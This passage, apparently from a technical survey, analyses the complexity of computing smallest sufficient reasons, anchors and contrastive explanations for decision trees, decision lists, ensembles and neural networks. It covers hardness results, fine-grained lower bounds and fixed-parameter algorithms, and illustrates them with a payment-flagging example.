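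Barceló and colleagues proved NP-hardness in 2020 with a different tree, starting from the dominating set problem in a network with directed links and no cycles. A dominating set contains, for every point, either the point itself or a point that links to it. In their tree, each point is a feature, and the input to explain has only ones. Every leaf of the other class gives a set containing one point and all the points that link to it, so the sufficient reasons are exactly the dominating sets. This tree is often much smaller, since it needs only one test for each point and one for each link.

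### Tables and monotone classifiers

The same argument applies to anchors in a table of labelled examples. Let x be the row to explain. Each row of another class differs from x on some set of features, and an anchor is a hitting set for these sets.

In the other direction, a family of sets can be written as a table with one row per set, plus a row of zeros as x. Minimum Anchor is therefore NP-hard, and W[2]-hard in k, even without a coverage requirement. Ordyniak and colleagues showed in 2023 that with a coverage requirement, the problem is a variant of dominating set. A feature dominates the rows whose value for that feature differs from x's. The chosen features must dominate every row of another class but leave at least c rows of x's class undominated.

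The construction is even simpler for a monotone classifier. We turn each set into a term that requires all its elements to be 1, and make class 0 the default. The payment rule already has this form, with one term for each of the sets {N, F}, {N, T}, {N, L} and {M, R}. A sufficient reason for the all-zeros input must fix at least one feature of every term at 0, so it is again a hitting set. Finding a smallest reason is therefore NP-hard and W[2]-hard for monotone classifiers, even though testing whether a given set of features is sufficient takes only one evaluation of the classifier.

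The result also covers decision sets and decision lists, since this construction produces a decision set. Here the hardness result is about explaining the default decision, for which it is easy to test whether a reason is sufficient.

The overview *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) seems to conflict with these results, since it lists minimum sufficient reasons as computable in polynomial time for decision trees and monotone classifiers. Unless P = NP, this can be true only of subset-minimal reasons, which one can find for both kinds of classifier by removing features one at a time.

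### How fast the exponent must grow

W[2]-hardness makes it unlikely that the exponent of n can be independent of k, but it leaves open how fast the exponent must grow with k. A running time of n^√k, for example, would be about n³ instead of n⁹ when k = 9.

In *Tight Lower Bounds for Certain Parameterized NP-Hard Problems*, Chen, Chor and colleagues proved that, under the standard assumption that FPT and W[1] are different, no algorithm finds a hitting set of size k in time n^o(k) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the input. Here o(k) is any exponent that grows more slowly than k, such as √k or k/log k. For dominating set, a related theorem also rules out time f(k) · n^o(k) for any function f. Both bounds also hold under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because it implies that FPT and W[1] are different.

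The bounds also apply to decision trees. We can write dominating set as a hitting set problem by taking, for each point, the set containing the point and its neighbours. A network with n points gives n sets, and the resulting tree has at most 2n² + 1 nodes. If an algorithm for trees ran in time f(k) · s^o(k), where s is the number of nodes, it would solve dominating set in time f(k) · n^o(k), because squaring n only doubles the exponent. The exponent for trees must therefore grow at least in proportion to k.

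This still allows an exponent such as k/10. To exclude it, we need a stronger assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the satisfiability of formulas with clauses of any length. As *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) states it, no algorithm solves this problem for v variables in time (2 − ε)^v times a polynomial, for any ε > 0. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm is substantially faster than trying all 2^v assignments.

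Under this hypothesis, no algorithm finds a dominating set of size k in time O(n^(k−ε)) for any k of at least 3. This is a theorem by Pǎtraşcu and Williams, in *On the possibility of faster SAT algorithms*. Their proof turns a formula into a network with exponentially many points, and we can use the same idea to obtain a family of sets:

1. Divide the v variables into k groups of equal size.
2. For each group, list all 2^(v/k) assignments to its variables. Each of these partial assignments is one element.
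3. For each group, add the set of all its partial assignments to the family.
4. For each clause, add the set of all partial assignments that make the clause true.

The k sets from step 3 have no elements in common, so a hitting set with k elements must contain exactly one partial assignment from each group. Together these form a complete assignment. Hitting the sets from step 4 means making every clause true, so a hitting set with k elements exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

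For a formula with 30 variables and 100 clauses, k = 3 gives three groups of ten variables and 3 · 1,024 = 3,072 elements. The family has 103 sets, and its decision tree has at most 632,833 nodes. There are 1,024³ ways to choose one element from each group, or about a billion, as many as there are assignments to the 30 variables. A much faster method for finding a reason with three features would therefore let us test the formula much faster too.

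The number of sets depends on the number of clauses, not the number of partial assignments, so the tree is larger than the number of features only by a factor polynomial in the number of clauses. For every fixed k of at least 2, an algorithm that takes time O(s^(k−ε)) on trees with s nodes would therefore decide satisfiability in time 2^(v(1−ε/k)) multiplied by a polynomial, which would refute the hypothesis. Starting from an arbitrary network would give a weaker result, because the tree would have about n² nodes, so a bound of n^k would become only s^(k/2).

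Pǎtraşcu and Williams also state this version in terms of set cover, the problem of choosing k of n sets that together contain every element of a universe. Exchanging the roles of sets and elements turns set cover into hitting set. Their result applies even when the universe is tiny compared with the number of sets, which corresponds to many features and few leaves of the other class.

Exhaustive search is close to the best possible on trees of this kind. It can read the family off the tree once and then check each feature set against the family instead of the tree. If the family contains few sets, the total time is not much more than n^k.

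For trees with more leaves, the search can be made somewhat faster. Pǎtraşcu and Williams's method for dominating set first lists all choices of k/2 points and records which points each choice leaves undominated. Multiplying two tables of these records shows which pairs of choices together dominate every point. With fast matrix multiplication, this takes n^(k+o(1)) steps for k of at least 7, compared with about n^(k+1) for the obvious search. The same method works for a tree with up to about n leaves of the other class, if the table records which leaves each choice fails to exclude.

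The search can also be faster when most features occur in few sets. If k features together hit every set in a family, at least one of them hits at least 1/k of the sets. In the payment family with five sets, a reason with two features must therefore include one that occurs in at least three sets. Only N does, so the search needs to try the five pairs that contain N instead of all 15.

*The Effect of Sparsity on k-Dominating Set and Related First-Order Graph Properties* (2023) shows that such savings reduce the running time by a factor of about n²/m for networks with n points and m links. For k of at least 3, no algorithm can do substantially better if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. If each point has only a few links, the exponent falls from k to k−1.

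Allowing a set larger than the smallest one does not remove k from the exponent either, at least for dominating set. According to *On the Parameterized Complexity of Approximating Dominating Set* (2017), the lower bounds hold even if the returned set may be larger than the smallest one by any factor that depends only on k.

All of these bounds depend on unproved hypotheses. Pǎtraşcu and Williams say their theorem can be read either as a lower bound for dominating set or as a possible route to a faster satisfiability algorithm. They had tried to find such an algorithm without success.

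### Global reasons

The construction from sets to trees fails for global sufficient reasons, because one can choose the values of the features as well as the features. For example, the tree for the sets {N, F}, {N, T}, {N, L} and {M, R} flags only four payments, one for each set. None of these payments has both F=1 and T=1, so the partial assignment F=1, T=1 forces the class "do not flag". But {F, T} is not a hitting set, because it contains no element of {N, L} or {M, R}.

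Ordyniak and colleagues therefore use a different problem, a version of Clique in which each point of the network has one of k colours and links join only points of different colours. The question is whether some k points, one of each colour, are all linked to each other. They turn each point into a feature.

The construction uses a small tree for each pair of colours, such as red and blue. The red-blue tree assigns class 1 if the input selects no red point, or if it selects exactly one red point and none of that point's blue neighbours. Otherwise it assigns class 0. If only k features may be used to force class 0 in every tree, they must select one point of each colour, and these points must all be linked to one another.

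The small trees have to be parts of one large tree, which needs extra tests that lead to them. Fixing the feature in one of these tests could cut off many small trees at once. To prevent this, Ordyniak and colleagues include 2^k copies of the whole collection below a complete tree of depth k. Fixing a feature in the upper tree removes at most half of the copies, so at least 2^(k−x) remain after x such choices. This is more than the k−x features still available, so at least one copy stays intact, and the reason has to force class 0 in all of that copy's small trees.

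The number of copies is 1,024 for k = 10 and about 10^15 for k = 50. A parameterized reduction allows this growth because it may take time f(k) · n^c, so the construction proves that finding a smallest global reason for a decision tree is W[1]-hard. NP-hardness requires a reduction that runs in polynomial time even when k grows with n, and this one does not. It is still unknown whether the problem is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist because it would imply that FPT and W[1] are equal. Ordyniak and colleagues note that natural problems are rarely W[1]-hard without being known to be NP-hard.

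The reduction also leaves k unchanged, so lower bounds for Clique carry over to global reasons. *Strong computational lower bounds via parameterized complexity* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2006) derives such bounds for Clique and other problems. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent for global reasons must therefore also grow at least in proportion to k.

For decision sets and lists, the hitting set argument works for global reasons without any copies. In the monotone construction, setting a feature to 1 can only help a term apply, so it never helps force class 0. If every 1 in the partial assignment is replaced by 0, the assignment still forces class 0, so its features must hit every term. Finding a smallest global reason is therefore NP-hard and W[2]-hard for these models.

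### Smallest changes in trees and decision sets

A sufficient reason for a decision on a tree has to include at least one element from every set in the family, whereas a contrastive explanation only has to contain one whole set. A smallest contrastive explanation is therefore a smallest set in the family.

Barceló and colleagues compute the size of this set in one pass from the leaves to the root. The value of a node is the smallest number of changes that lead from there to a leaf of the other class. A leaf of the other class has the value 0, and a leaf of the original class has the value ∞. For an inner node, compare the two branches:

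- the branch that the input already follows costs as much as the value of the node below it
- the opposite branch costs one more than the value of the node below it

The value of the inner node is the smaller of these two costs. The calculation for the payment with six zeros follows. The two copies of the M-then-R test have the same values, so they share rows.

| Node | Cost of leaving the feature at 0 | Cost of changing it to 1 | Value |
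|---|---|---|---|
| R | ∞ | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| M | ∞ | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| T | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| N | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

The root has the value 2, so flagging the payment requires at least two changes. Following the branches that need fewer changes down from the root shows which changes to make. Both branches at the root need two, so one can either leave N at 0 and change M and R, or change N and one of F, T or L. The calculation takes linear time. It also works for free binary decision diagrams, where the number of paths may be exponential, because it visits each node only once.

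For decision sets, the difficulty depends on the direction of the change. To get an unflagged payment flagged, we only need to make one term apply, so we can choose the term with the fewest unmet conditions. To get a flagged payment unflagged, we have to make every term that applies fail, without making another one apply.

Every term of the decision set applies to a payment with all six features, so to change its class we have to change at least one feature in each of the four terms. The smallest sets of changes are {N, M} and {N, R}, which are also the smallest sufficient reasons for the payment with six zeros. The smallest sets of changes and the smallest sufficient reasons match in this way for every monotone classifier that gives the all-ones input class 1 and the all-zeros input class 0. To test whether A is a sufficient reason for the all-zeros input, we keep the features in A at 0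 and set the rest to 1, which gives the same input as changing the features in A from 1 to 0 in the all-ones input.

Finding a smallest contrastive explanation is therefore NP-hard and W[2]-hard in k for decision sets and decision lists. Ordyniak and colleagues proved only W[1]-hardness in the 2024 version of their work.

Decision trees avoid this difficulty because they list the ways to reach each class as separate leaves, but the tree can be very large. Suppose a rule flags a payment if both warnings in any of 20 separate pairs occur. A decision set needs 20 terms for this rule, while a tree needs more than a million leaves for unflagged payments. There are 2^20 possible payments with exactly one warning from each pair. The tree can leave such a payment unflagged only after checking the missing warning in every pair, so no two of these payments can end at the same leaf.

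### Smallest changes in shallow and deep networks

For neural networks, finding a smallest change is NP-complete even with a small, fixed number of layers. The proof by Barceló and colleagues uses Vertex Cover, which asks for at most k points of a graph that include an endpoint of every link. They build a neural network that assigns class 1 if the points selected by its input cover every link. The smallest change to the all-zeros input that gives class 1 is then a smallest vertex cover.

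This proof does not show that the problem is hard for small k, because Vertex Cover is fixed-parameter tractable. An algorithm can solve it in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the network. But if we replace the two-endpoint links with sets of any size, the same construction encodes Hitting Set, so finding a smallest change is W[2]-hard even with a fixed number of layers.

Barceló and colleagues asked whether the problem gets harder as networks get deeper. Proving the problem NP-complete does not settle this, because it is NP-complete for shallow and deep networks alike. They therefore used the parameterized classes W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on. Like W[1] and W[2], these classes come from questions about circuits in which one may switch on k inputs. The circuits consist only of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The number in brackets limits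 how many gates with many inputs may lie on any path through the circuit.

The result applies to ReLU networks whose weights have a number of digits at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of neurons. For a network with 3t + 3 layers, finding a smallest change is hard for W(Maj)[t] and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. The hardness proof shows that such networks can simulate majority circuits without additional depth. The membership proof converts the network into a majority circuit with only a few more layers.

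With t = 1, the result places the problem for six-layer networks in W(Maj)[10]. With t = 11, it shows that the problem for 36-layer networks is hard for W(Maj)[11]. If each class in the sequence is strictly larger than the one before, as researchers assume, the problem is harder for 36 layers than for six and, in general, harder for 9t + 27 layers than for 3t + 3.

The comparison is coarse, since it does not separate six layers from 20. It also has little effect on the size-bounded search, which evaluates about n^k inputs for a network of any depth. The additional hardness applies only to finding smallest changes, where it limits which better algorithms could exist.

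### Hard trees and trained trees

Hardness proofs show that no algorithm is fast on all trees, but the trees they use are very different from trained ones. In the construction from hitting set, every path to class 1 tests all n features and ends at a leaf that only one input reaches. In the example with 30 variables and 100 clauses, at most 103 of the 2^3072 possible inputs get class 1. A learning algorithm is unlikely to build such a tree, because it would need training data for these few inputs and would have to test thousands of features to separate them from the rest.

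Trained trees usually have shorter paths. Izza and colleagues limited theirs to a depth of 16, so no set in the family of such a tree has more than 16 features, compared with 1,024 in the sets for the groups of variables in the example above. Small sets allow a different kind of search, which branches on the elements of one set at a time.

The experiments by Audemard and colleagues also suggest that trained trees are easier than the worst case, since quick methods found reasons almost as small as the smallest ones. NP-hardness and W[2]-hardness are consistent with this, because both allow most trees to be easy.

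The lower bounds on the exponent also describe what happens as n grows, so they give no running time for a particular tree. With 100 features and k = 5, they do not rule out an algorithm a thousand times faster than testing all 79 million sets.

Barceló and colleagues call their focus on the worst case a limitation and suggest looking for parameters that better capture how hard a model is to explain in practice. Artelt and colleagues call for research on average-case performance, and point out that an explanation can be useful even if finding an optimal one is hard. For a single tree, the family of sets already gives a better indication of this difficulty than the number of features. Before starting a search, one can compute the family in polynomial time, remove the redundant sets, and see how many remain and how large they are.

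## Second parameters that make the search fixed-parameter tractable

With the size bound k as the only parameter, finding a smallest sufficient reason is W[2]-hard even for a single decision tree. But if a second quantity, such as the depth of the tree, is also small, there is often an algorithm whose running time does not have k in the exponent of the input size n.

### Branching on the features that differ

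Let x be the row to explain in a table of labelled examples, and let d be the largest number of features on which a row of another class differs from x. In 2023, Ordyniak and colleagues showed that finding an anchor with at most k features takes about d^k steps, times a polynomial in the table's size. Their algorithm uses the hitting-set equivalence, by which a set of features is an anchor exactly when it contains, for every row of another class, at least one feature on which that row differs from x.

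1. Start with the empty set A.
2. Look for a row of another class that agrees with x on all features in A. If there is none, A is an anchor, so record it and end this branch.
3. If there is such a row and A already has k features, end this branch without a result.
4. Otherwise, take each of the at most d features on which the row differs from x, add it to a separate copy of A, and go back to step 2 with each copy.

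Let H be any anchor with at most k features. Whenever the algorithm branches, H contains at least one of the features it can add, so some branch adds only features from H. That branch ends with an anchor contained in H. The algorithm therefore finds every subset-minimal anchor with at most k features. It can also handle a coverage requirement by counting the coverage of each anchor it records, because an anchor never has more coverage than a smaller anchor it contains.

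Suppose x is the payment whose six features are all 0, and the table has four flagged payments, which differ from x on {N, F}, {N, T}, {N, L} and {M, R}. With k = 2, the algorithm produces four branches.

| First row | Feature added | Next row | Feature added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {N, F} | N | {M, R} | M | {N, M} is an anchor |
| {N, F} | N | {M, R} | R | {N, R} is an anchor |
| {N, F} | F | {N, T} | N | No anchor: {M, R} remains |
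| {N, F} | F | {N, T} | T | No anchor: {N, L} remains |

The algorithm checks seven sets, including the empty set and the two single features, while an exhaustive search would check up to 22. Both anchors are also sufficient reasons for the payment rule, because the rule gives the same four difference sets.

The number of branches does not depend on the number of features. With d = 10 and k = 5, there are at most 100,000 branches, whether the table has 100 features or 784. An exhaustive search would have to test 79 million sets for 100 features and 2.45 trillion for 784.

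For large d the advantage disappears, because the algorithm can reach the same set several times by adding its features in different orders. With 100 features and k = 5, the worst case at d = 38 is about 79 million branches, about as many as there are sets. Branching on the remaining row with the fewest differing features helps, and a row with only one causes no branching.

Ordyniak and colleagues point to earlier work that found surprisingly small differences between examples in real datasets. That work compared every pair of examples, whereas d only counts the differences between x and the rows of other classes, so d may be even smaller.

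A small d is not enough without a small k. If every row of another class differs from x on exactly two features, we can draw a graph whose vertices are the features and whose edges each join the two features on which a row differs from x. A smallest anchor is then a smallest vertex cover of this graph, and finding one is NP-hard.

### Branching on the leaves of a shallow tree

Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is fixed-parameter tractable in the tree's depth h and the size bound k together. This follows from the hitting-set equivalence and is similar to the theorems of Ordyniak and colleagues on decision trees, which do not use depth as a parameter. For the current set A of features fixed to their values in e, the search deletes the branches that contradict those values and looks for a remaining leaf of the other class. The path to that leaf tests at most h features,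 and the search must add to A one whose required value on the path differs from its value in e. Branching on these features up to depth k takes at most about h^k walks through the tree.

For a tree with 16 levels, the maximum Izza and colleagues allowed, 100 features and k = 7, the branching search makes at most 286 million tests. At a million tests a second, that takes less than five minutes, while testing every set of at most seven features would take almost five hours. With 784 features and k = 5, branching takes about one second and testing every set of at most five features takes about 28 days.

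The depth is only an upper limit on the number of choices. The payments tree has a depth of six, but no flagged leaf differs from the payment with six zeros on more than three features.

The method also finds smallest global sufficient reasons. A partial assignment forces a class exactly when it contradicts at least one condition on the path to each leaf of the other class. For example, to force "do not flag" in the payments tree, we contradict the path N=1, F=1 by setting N=0 or F=0. Only one value contradicts each condition, so there are again at most h choices per step. This is consistent with the problem being W[1]-hard when k is the only parameter, because the trees in the hardness proof become deeper as the network grows.

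### Tables with a simple structure

The other results for tables use a network with one point for each feature and one for each row other than x. The network links each row to the features on which that row differs from x. Rank-width and twin-width, two measures of the network's complexity, can serve as parameters.

Rank-width is based on dividing a network's points into two groups, then dividing each group again until only single points are left. For each group, a matrix of zeros and ones records which points inside it link to which points outside. Korhonen and Sokołowski (2024), in *Almost-linear time parameterized algorithm for rankwidth via dynamic rankwidth*, define the width of a division as the largest rank of any of these matrices in arithmetic modulo 2. The rank-width of the network is the smallest width of any division. If a group's matrix has rank r, the points in the group have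 at most 2^r different patterns of links to the outside.

For the four flagged payments, one group consists of the first two rows and the features F and T. Both rows link to N outside the group, while F and T have no outside links, so there are only two patterns and the matrix has rank 1. Dividing the whole network in this way never gives a higher rank, so its rank-width is 1. A dense network can also have a low rank-width. For example, the rank-width is 1 if every point links to every other.

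Ordyniak and colleagues proved that a small rank-width is enough by itself, without a bound on k or d. Their algorithm works through the groups from small to large and gives the same label to points with the same links to the outside. It does not need to remember which features it has chosen in a group. For the rest of the network, only the following matters:

- which labels occur among the chosen features
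- which labels occur among the rows of other classes that the chosen features do not yet exclude
- which labels occur among the rows counted towards the coverage, and how many rows that is

For each combination, the algorithm keeps only the smallest number of chosen features. With w labels and a required coverage of c, there are about 2^(3w) · c combinations. To join two groups, the algorithm compares every combination for one with every combination for the other. With c = 10, that is about 26 million pairs for three labels and more than 100 billion for five. The exponent of the table's size stays the same, but the algorithm is practical only for very few labels.

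The twin-width of a network is defined by merging its points two at a time until one is left. After each merge, the link from the new point to a third point is red if only one of the merged points was linked to that third point, or if either link was already red. In the network for the four payments, merging M and R creates no red links because both link only to the fourth row. Merging the first two rows creates red links to F and T. The twin-width is the smallest number t for which some sequence of merges never gives any point more than t red links.

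Every class of networks with bounded rank-width also has bounded twin-width. The converse is false, because planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links, have bounded twin-width but can have arbitrarily high rank-width. Results for twin-width therefore cover more tables, but they are weaker. Ordyniak and colleagues showed that finding a smallest anchor is fixed-parameter tractable in twin-width and k together if the input includes a best possible sequence of merges.

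Needing a good merge sequence is a serious restriction. Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *Computing Twin-Width via Treedepth and Vertex Integrity*, note that recognizing networks with a twin-width of at most four is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fixed-parameter algorithm parameterized by twin-width that finds even an approximately good sequence. Ganian and Rocton give one for networks with small treedepth, a stricter measure of closeness to a tree. Their algorithm does not help here, because these networks also have small rank-width, and the rank-width algorithm needs neither a merge sequence nor a small k. However, good sequences can be found for planar networks and many other standard classes.

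If k is not bounded, the problem remains NP-hard even when twin-width is bounded and d is 2. This follows by a reduction from Vertex Cover, which is NP-hard even on planar graphs. Each vertex becomes a feature, and each edge becomes a row that differs from x only on the edge's two endpoints. The resulting table's graph is the original graph with an extra vertex in the middle of each edge, so it is still planar and its twin-width is bounded.

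In total, Ordyniak and colleagues classified all 32 combinations of five parameters: k, d, the required coverage c, rank-width and twin-width.

| Parameters | Combinations | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-width, with or without others | 16 | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| k with d, twin-width or both, without rank-width | 6 | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| k alone, or k with c | 2 | W[2]-hard, in XP |
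| Neither k nor rank-width | 8 | NP-hard at fixed values |

Adding c to a combination of parameters never changes the problem's complexity, so the results also hold if the anchor must cover a given share, rather than a given number, of the rows in its class.

The same results apply to a single decision tree if we write its family of sets as a table with one row for each leaf of the other class. A smallest sufficient reason is then easy to find when the table's network has small rank-width.

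### Short rules in a decision list

For decision lists, a similar kind of branching finds smallest contrastive explanations. Let a be the number of conditions in the longest rule. The algorithm by Ordyniak and colleagues tries each rule that assigns the other class as a target and looks for the smallest change that makes this rule decide:

1. Flip every feature whose value violates a condition of the target rule.
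2. If more than k features have been flipped, end this branch.
3. If no rule above the target applies, the flipped features are a contrastive explanation.
4. Otherwise, choose a rule above the target that applies. Branch on its features, flipping one in each branch, but leave out features that are already flipped or that occur in the target rule. Go back to step 2.

Flipping a feature of the target rule would stop that rule from applying, and flipping a feature twice would undo an earlier choice. Each branching has at most a options and each branch flips at most k features, so the total time is at most about a^k times the square of the list's length. With at most three conditions per rule (a = 3) and k = 5, each target has at most 243 branches.

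The list from the beginning has six rules: if M=1 and R=1, flag; else if N=0, do not flag; else if F=1, flag; else if T=1, flag; else if L=1, flag; else do not flag. Its first rule flags the payment with all six features. Only the second and last rules can leave a payment unflagged.

If N=0 is the target, the algorithm flips N. The first rule still applies, so the algorithm branches on M and R. Both branches succeed and give {N, M} and {N, R}. If the last rule is the target, all four flagging rules above it have to fail. This requires four flips (F, T, L and either M or R), so with k = 2 every branch ends without a result.

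This method does not work for sufficient reasons in general. The branching works because any rule that blocks the target has at most *a* conditions, so there are at most *a* ways to eliminate it. For a sufficient reason, even checking whether an input of the other class remains is coNP-hard for rules with three conditions, even when no features are fixed. An algorithm running in *a^k* times polynomial time would solve this problem in polynomial time, so none exists unless P = NP.

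The default decisions of a decision set are an exception. A sufficient reason for a default decision must contradict every term, and the input violates at most a conditions in each term. We can therefore pick a term that the fixed values do not yet contradict and branch on the conditions in it that the input violates, which again gives at most a^k branches.

Ordyniak and colleagues also extend the contrastive algorithm to ensembles of decision lists. If an ensemble has s lists with at most m rules each, the algorithm first tries every way of choosing one rule per list to decide that list's output. There are at most m^s combinations, and the algorithm keeps those that would give a majority for the other class. For each combination it keeps, it branches as before until all the chosen rules decide. With ten rules per list, three lists give at most 1,000 combinations and ten lists give up to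 ten billion.

### Merging an ensemble into one tree

An ensemble of ℓ decision trees is equivalent to one larger tree. We can build it by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third tree to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each path then passes through one leaf of every original tree and ends in the majority class of those leaves. If each original tree has at most m leaves, the merged tree has at most m^ℓ.

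The three small trees for the payment rule have five, three and one leaves, so the merged tree has 15. The third tree always votes to flag, so wherever the first tree also votes to flag, the payment already has two of the three votes and the copy of the second tree can shrink to a single leaf. This happens at three of the first tree's leaves and reduces the total to nine, which gives the original payments tree.

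Merging is feasible only for very small ensembles. Three trees with ten leaves each become one tree with at most 1,000 leaves, while for 100 such trees the bound is 10^100.

Ordyniak and colleagues use the merged tree to find subset-minimal sufficient reasons and smallest contrastive explanations. Finding either one takes polynomial time on a single tree, and therefore also on an ensemble when ℓ is fixed. Running the size-bounded search on the merged tree finds a smallest sufficient reason in about n^k · m^ℓ steps, which is polynomial when both k and ℓ are fixed.

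The branching also works for an ensemble of ℓ shallow trees, since merging them gives a tree at most ℓ times as deep as the deepest one. Three trees of depth four merge into a tree of depth at most 12, so for k = 5 there are at most 12^5 = 248,832 branches, however many features there are.

A small number of trees is not enough without a bound on k, because finding a smallest sufficient reason is already NP-hard for one tree. Even with k = 0, the number of trees probably cannot be removed from the exponent of m. The proof uses the coloured version of Clique, which asks for q linked points, one of each of q colours. Ordyniak and colleagues turn the points into features and build the following trees:

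- for each pair of colours, a tree that votes for class 1 only if the input selects exactly one point of each of the two colours and these points are linked
- trees that always vote for class 0, one fewer than there are pairs of colours

Class 1 then gets a majority only if all the trees for pairs vote for it. The empty set is a sufficient reason for the all-zeros input exactly when the ensemble puts every input in class 0, which happens exactly when no q points of the required kind exist. The ensemble has only five trees for q = 3 and 89 for q = 10. A fixed-parameter algorithm with the number of trees as the parameter would therefore also yield a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique, even if it could only test the empty set.

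The trees in this proof are few but large, since each tree for a pair of colours needs at least one leaf for every link between those colours. An ensemble of many tiny trees is also hard to explain when k is constant. We therefore have to limit both the number of trees and their size to obtain a fixed-parameter algorithm.

### A general theorem about circuits

Ordyniak and colleagues obtain this result, and several others, from a theorem about Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates in which the input gates carry the values of the features, and every other gate computes "and", "or", "not" or a majority of the gates that feed into it. The output gate gives the class. By this theorem, finding a smallest explanation is fixed-parameter tractable in the rank-width of the circuit if the number of majority gates is at most a constant. This holds for all four types of explanation: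 sufficient reasons, contrastive explanations and the global versions of both.

To apply the theorem to a decision tree, one first translates the tree into a circuit with an input gate and a "not" gate for each feature. Each leaf of the rarer class gets an "and" gate that checks the conditions on the path to that leaf, and an "or" gate combines the results. The payments tree has four leaves for "do not flag" and five for "flag", so its circuit needs four "and" gates. For an ensemble, a majority gate counts the outputs of the members' circuits. Removing the "and" gates from a single tree's circuit leaves no loops, so a circuit with few "and" gates is close to a tree in structure and has small rank-width.

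The next step is to express "S is a sufficient reason" in monadic second-order logic, whose formulas can refer to the gates, the connections between them and sets of gates. A set of gates is consistent if some input gives the value 1 to exactly the gates in the set. A formula can check this gate by gate. For example, an "and" gate must be in the set exactly when all the gates that feed into it are. S is a sufficient reason for e if every consistent set that matches e on the features in S also matches e on the output gate.

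This formula has the same length for every circuit without majority gates, and each majority gate lengthens it by a fixed amount. Finally, a general algorithm finds the smallest set S that satisfies the formula.

For this step, Ordyniak and colleagues cite a theorem from *A logic-based algorithmic meta-theorem for mim-width* (Bergougnoux, Dreier and Jaffke, 2022). But the theorem covers an extension of existential monadic second-order logic, in which formulas can express that certain sets exist but not that a condition holds for all sets. It therefore does not directly cover the formula for sufficient reasons, which requires a condition to hold for every consistent set.

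An older theorem by Courcelle, Makowsky and Rotics allows both kinds of statement, so it closes this gap for the circuits of single trees, decision sets and decision lists. For an ensemble of ℓ models, one can first replace the majority gate with an "and" gate for each group of models just large enough for a majority, and an "or" gate that combines them. Three models need three such "and" gates, and 11 models need 462. This number depends only on ℓ, so the results for small ensembles hold. The general theorem also allows majority gates with any number of inputs, which would need a separate argument.

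The table below lists what must be small for each type of model. The diagrams in the last two rows are ordered, meaning that all paths in a diagram test the features in the same order. The results for these diagrams come from the 2024 version by Ordyniak and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Leaves of the rarer class |
| Ensemble of decision trees | Number of trees, and leaves of the rarer class in each |
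| Decision set or list | Number of rules |
| Ensemble of decision sets or lists | Number of models, and rules in each |
| Ensemble of diagrams with a common feature order | Number of diagrams, and width of each |
| Ensemble of diagrams with different feature orders | Number of diagrams, and size of each |

The size bound k does not appear in the table, so these results also cover decisions whose smallest reasons are long. The number of features and the length of the rules can be large too. Having few rules is enough for tractability because each rule either requires a given feature to be 1, requires it to be 0, or does not mention it. With t rules, there are therefore at most 3^t kinds of features, and features of the same kind are interchangeable except for their values in e.

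The width of a diagram is the largest number of nodes that test the same feature. A diagram can be narrow but very long, so a bound on width is less restrictive than one on size. Bounding the width is enough to make the search fixed-parameter tractable only if all the diagrams use the same feature order. With different orders, the problem is coNP-hard even for a constant number of diagrams of constant width.

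The theorem shows which parameters make a fixed-parameter algorithm possible, but the algorithm it provides is far too slow to run. For three trees with ten leaves each, five in each class, Ordyniak and colleagues' bound on the rank-width of the circuit is 3 · 2^15 = 98,304. The actual rank-width is much lower, but according to Korhonen and Sokołowski, all known fixed-parameter algorithms for computing rank-width take time at least double-exponential in it, and at a rank-width of ten, 2^(2^10) already has 309 digits. Evaluating the formula adds another factor, which Bergougnoux and colleagues describe as a tower of exponentials whose height depends on the formula's length. Merging the same three trees instead gives a single tree with at most 1,000 leaves, which an ordinary computer can search.

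A single tree also allows a simple direct method if the other class has only m leaves. For every set of these leaves, the algorithm stores the smallest number of features that must be fixed to make them all unreachable, updating these numbers one feature at a time. This takes about 2^m · n steps for n features. With 20 leaves and 100 features, that is about 105 million steps, or roughly a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second. The method exceeds the general theorem's time bound only when the input belongs to the rarer class, because the other class may then have many leaves.

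## Finding a smallest reason with SAT and hitting-set solvers

When no second parameter is small, practitioners who want an exact smallest reason usually use solvers, general programs that look for solutions to logical or linear constraints. Solvers can take exponential time, but they are often fast in practice. Practitioners can often use them to find a smallest reason after testing only a few feature sets, because each failed test also rules out many other sets.

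### Reasons and contrastive explanations as hitting sets

For a decision tree, the sufficient reasons are the hitting sets of a family of feature sets that we can read off its leaves. More generally, for any classifier, a set A of features is a sufficient reason for the decision on an input e exactly when A shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation for that decision.

To prove this, suppose first that A shares no feature with some contrastive explanation C. Then changing only features in C can change the decision, and this leaves all the features in A at their values in e. So A is not a sufficient reason.

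If A is not a sufficient reason, some input agrees with e on A but gets another class. The features on which this input differs from e form a contrastive explanation, and none of them is in A.

The proof works for features with any number of values. It is enough to hit the subset-minimal contrastive explanations, because every contrastive explanation contains one. For the payment with six zeros, the subset-minimal ones are {N, F}, {N, T}, {N, L} and {M, R}.

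Conversely, a set is a contrastive explanation exactly when it shares a feature with every sufficient reason. For example, {M, R} is a contrastive explanation, and all four subset-minimal reasons for the payment contain M or R. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) derives both directions from Reiter's 1987 theorem on fault diagnosis.

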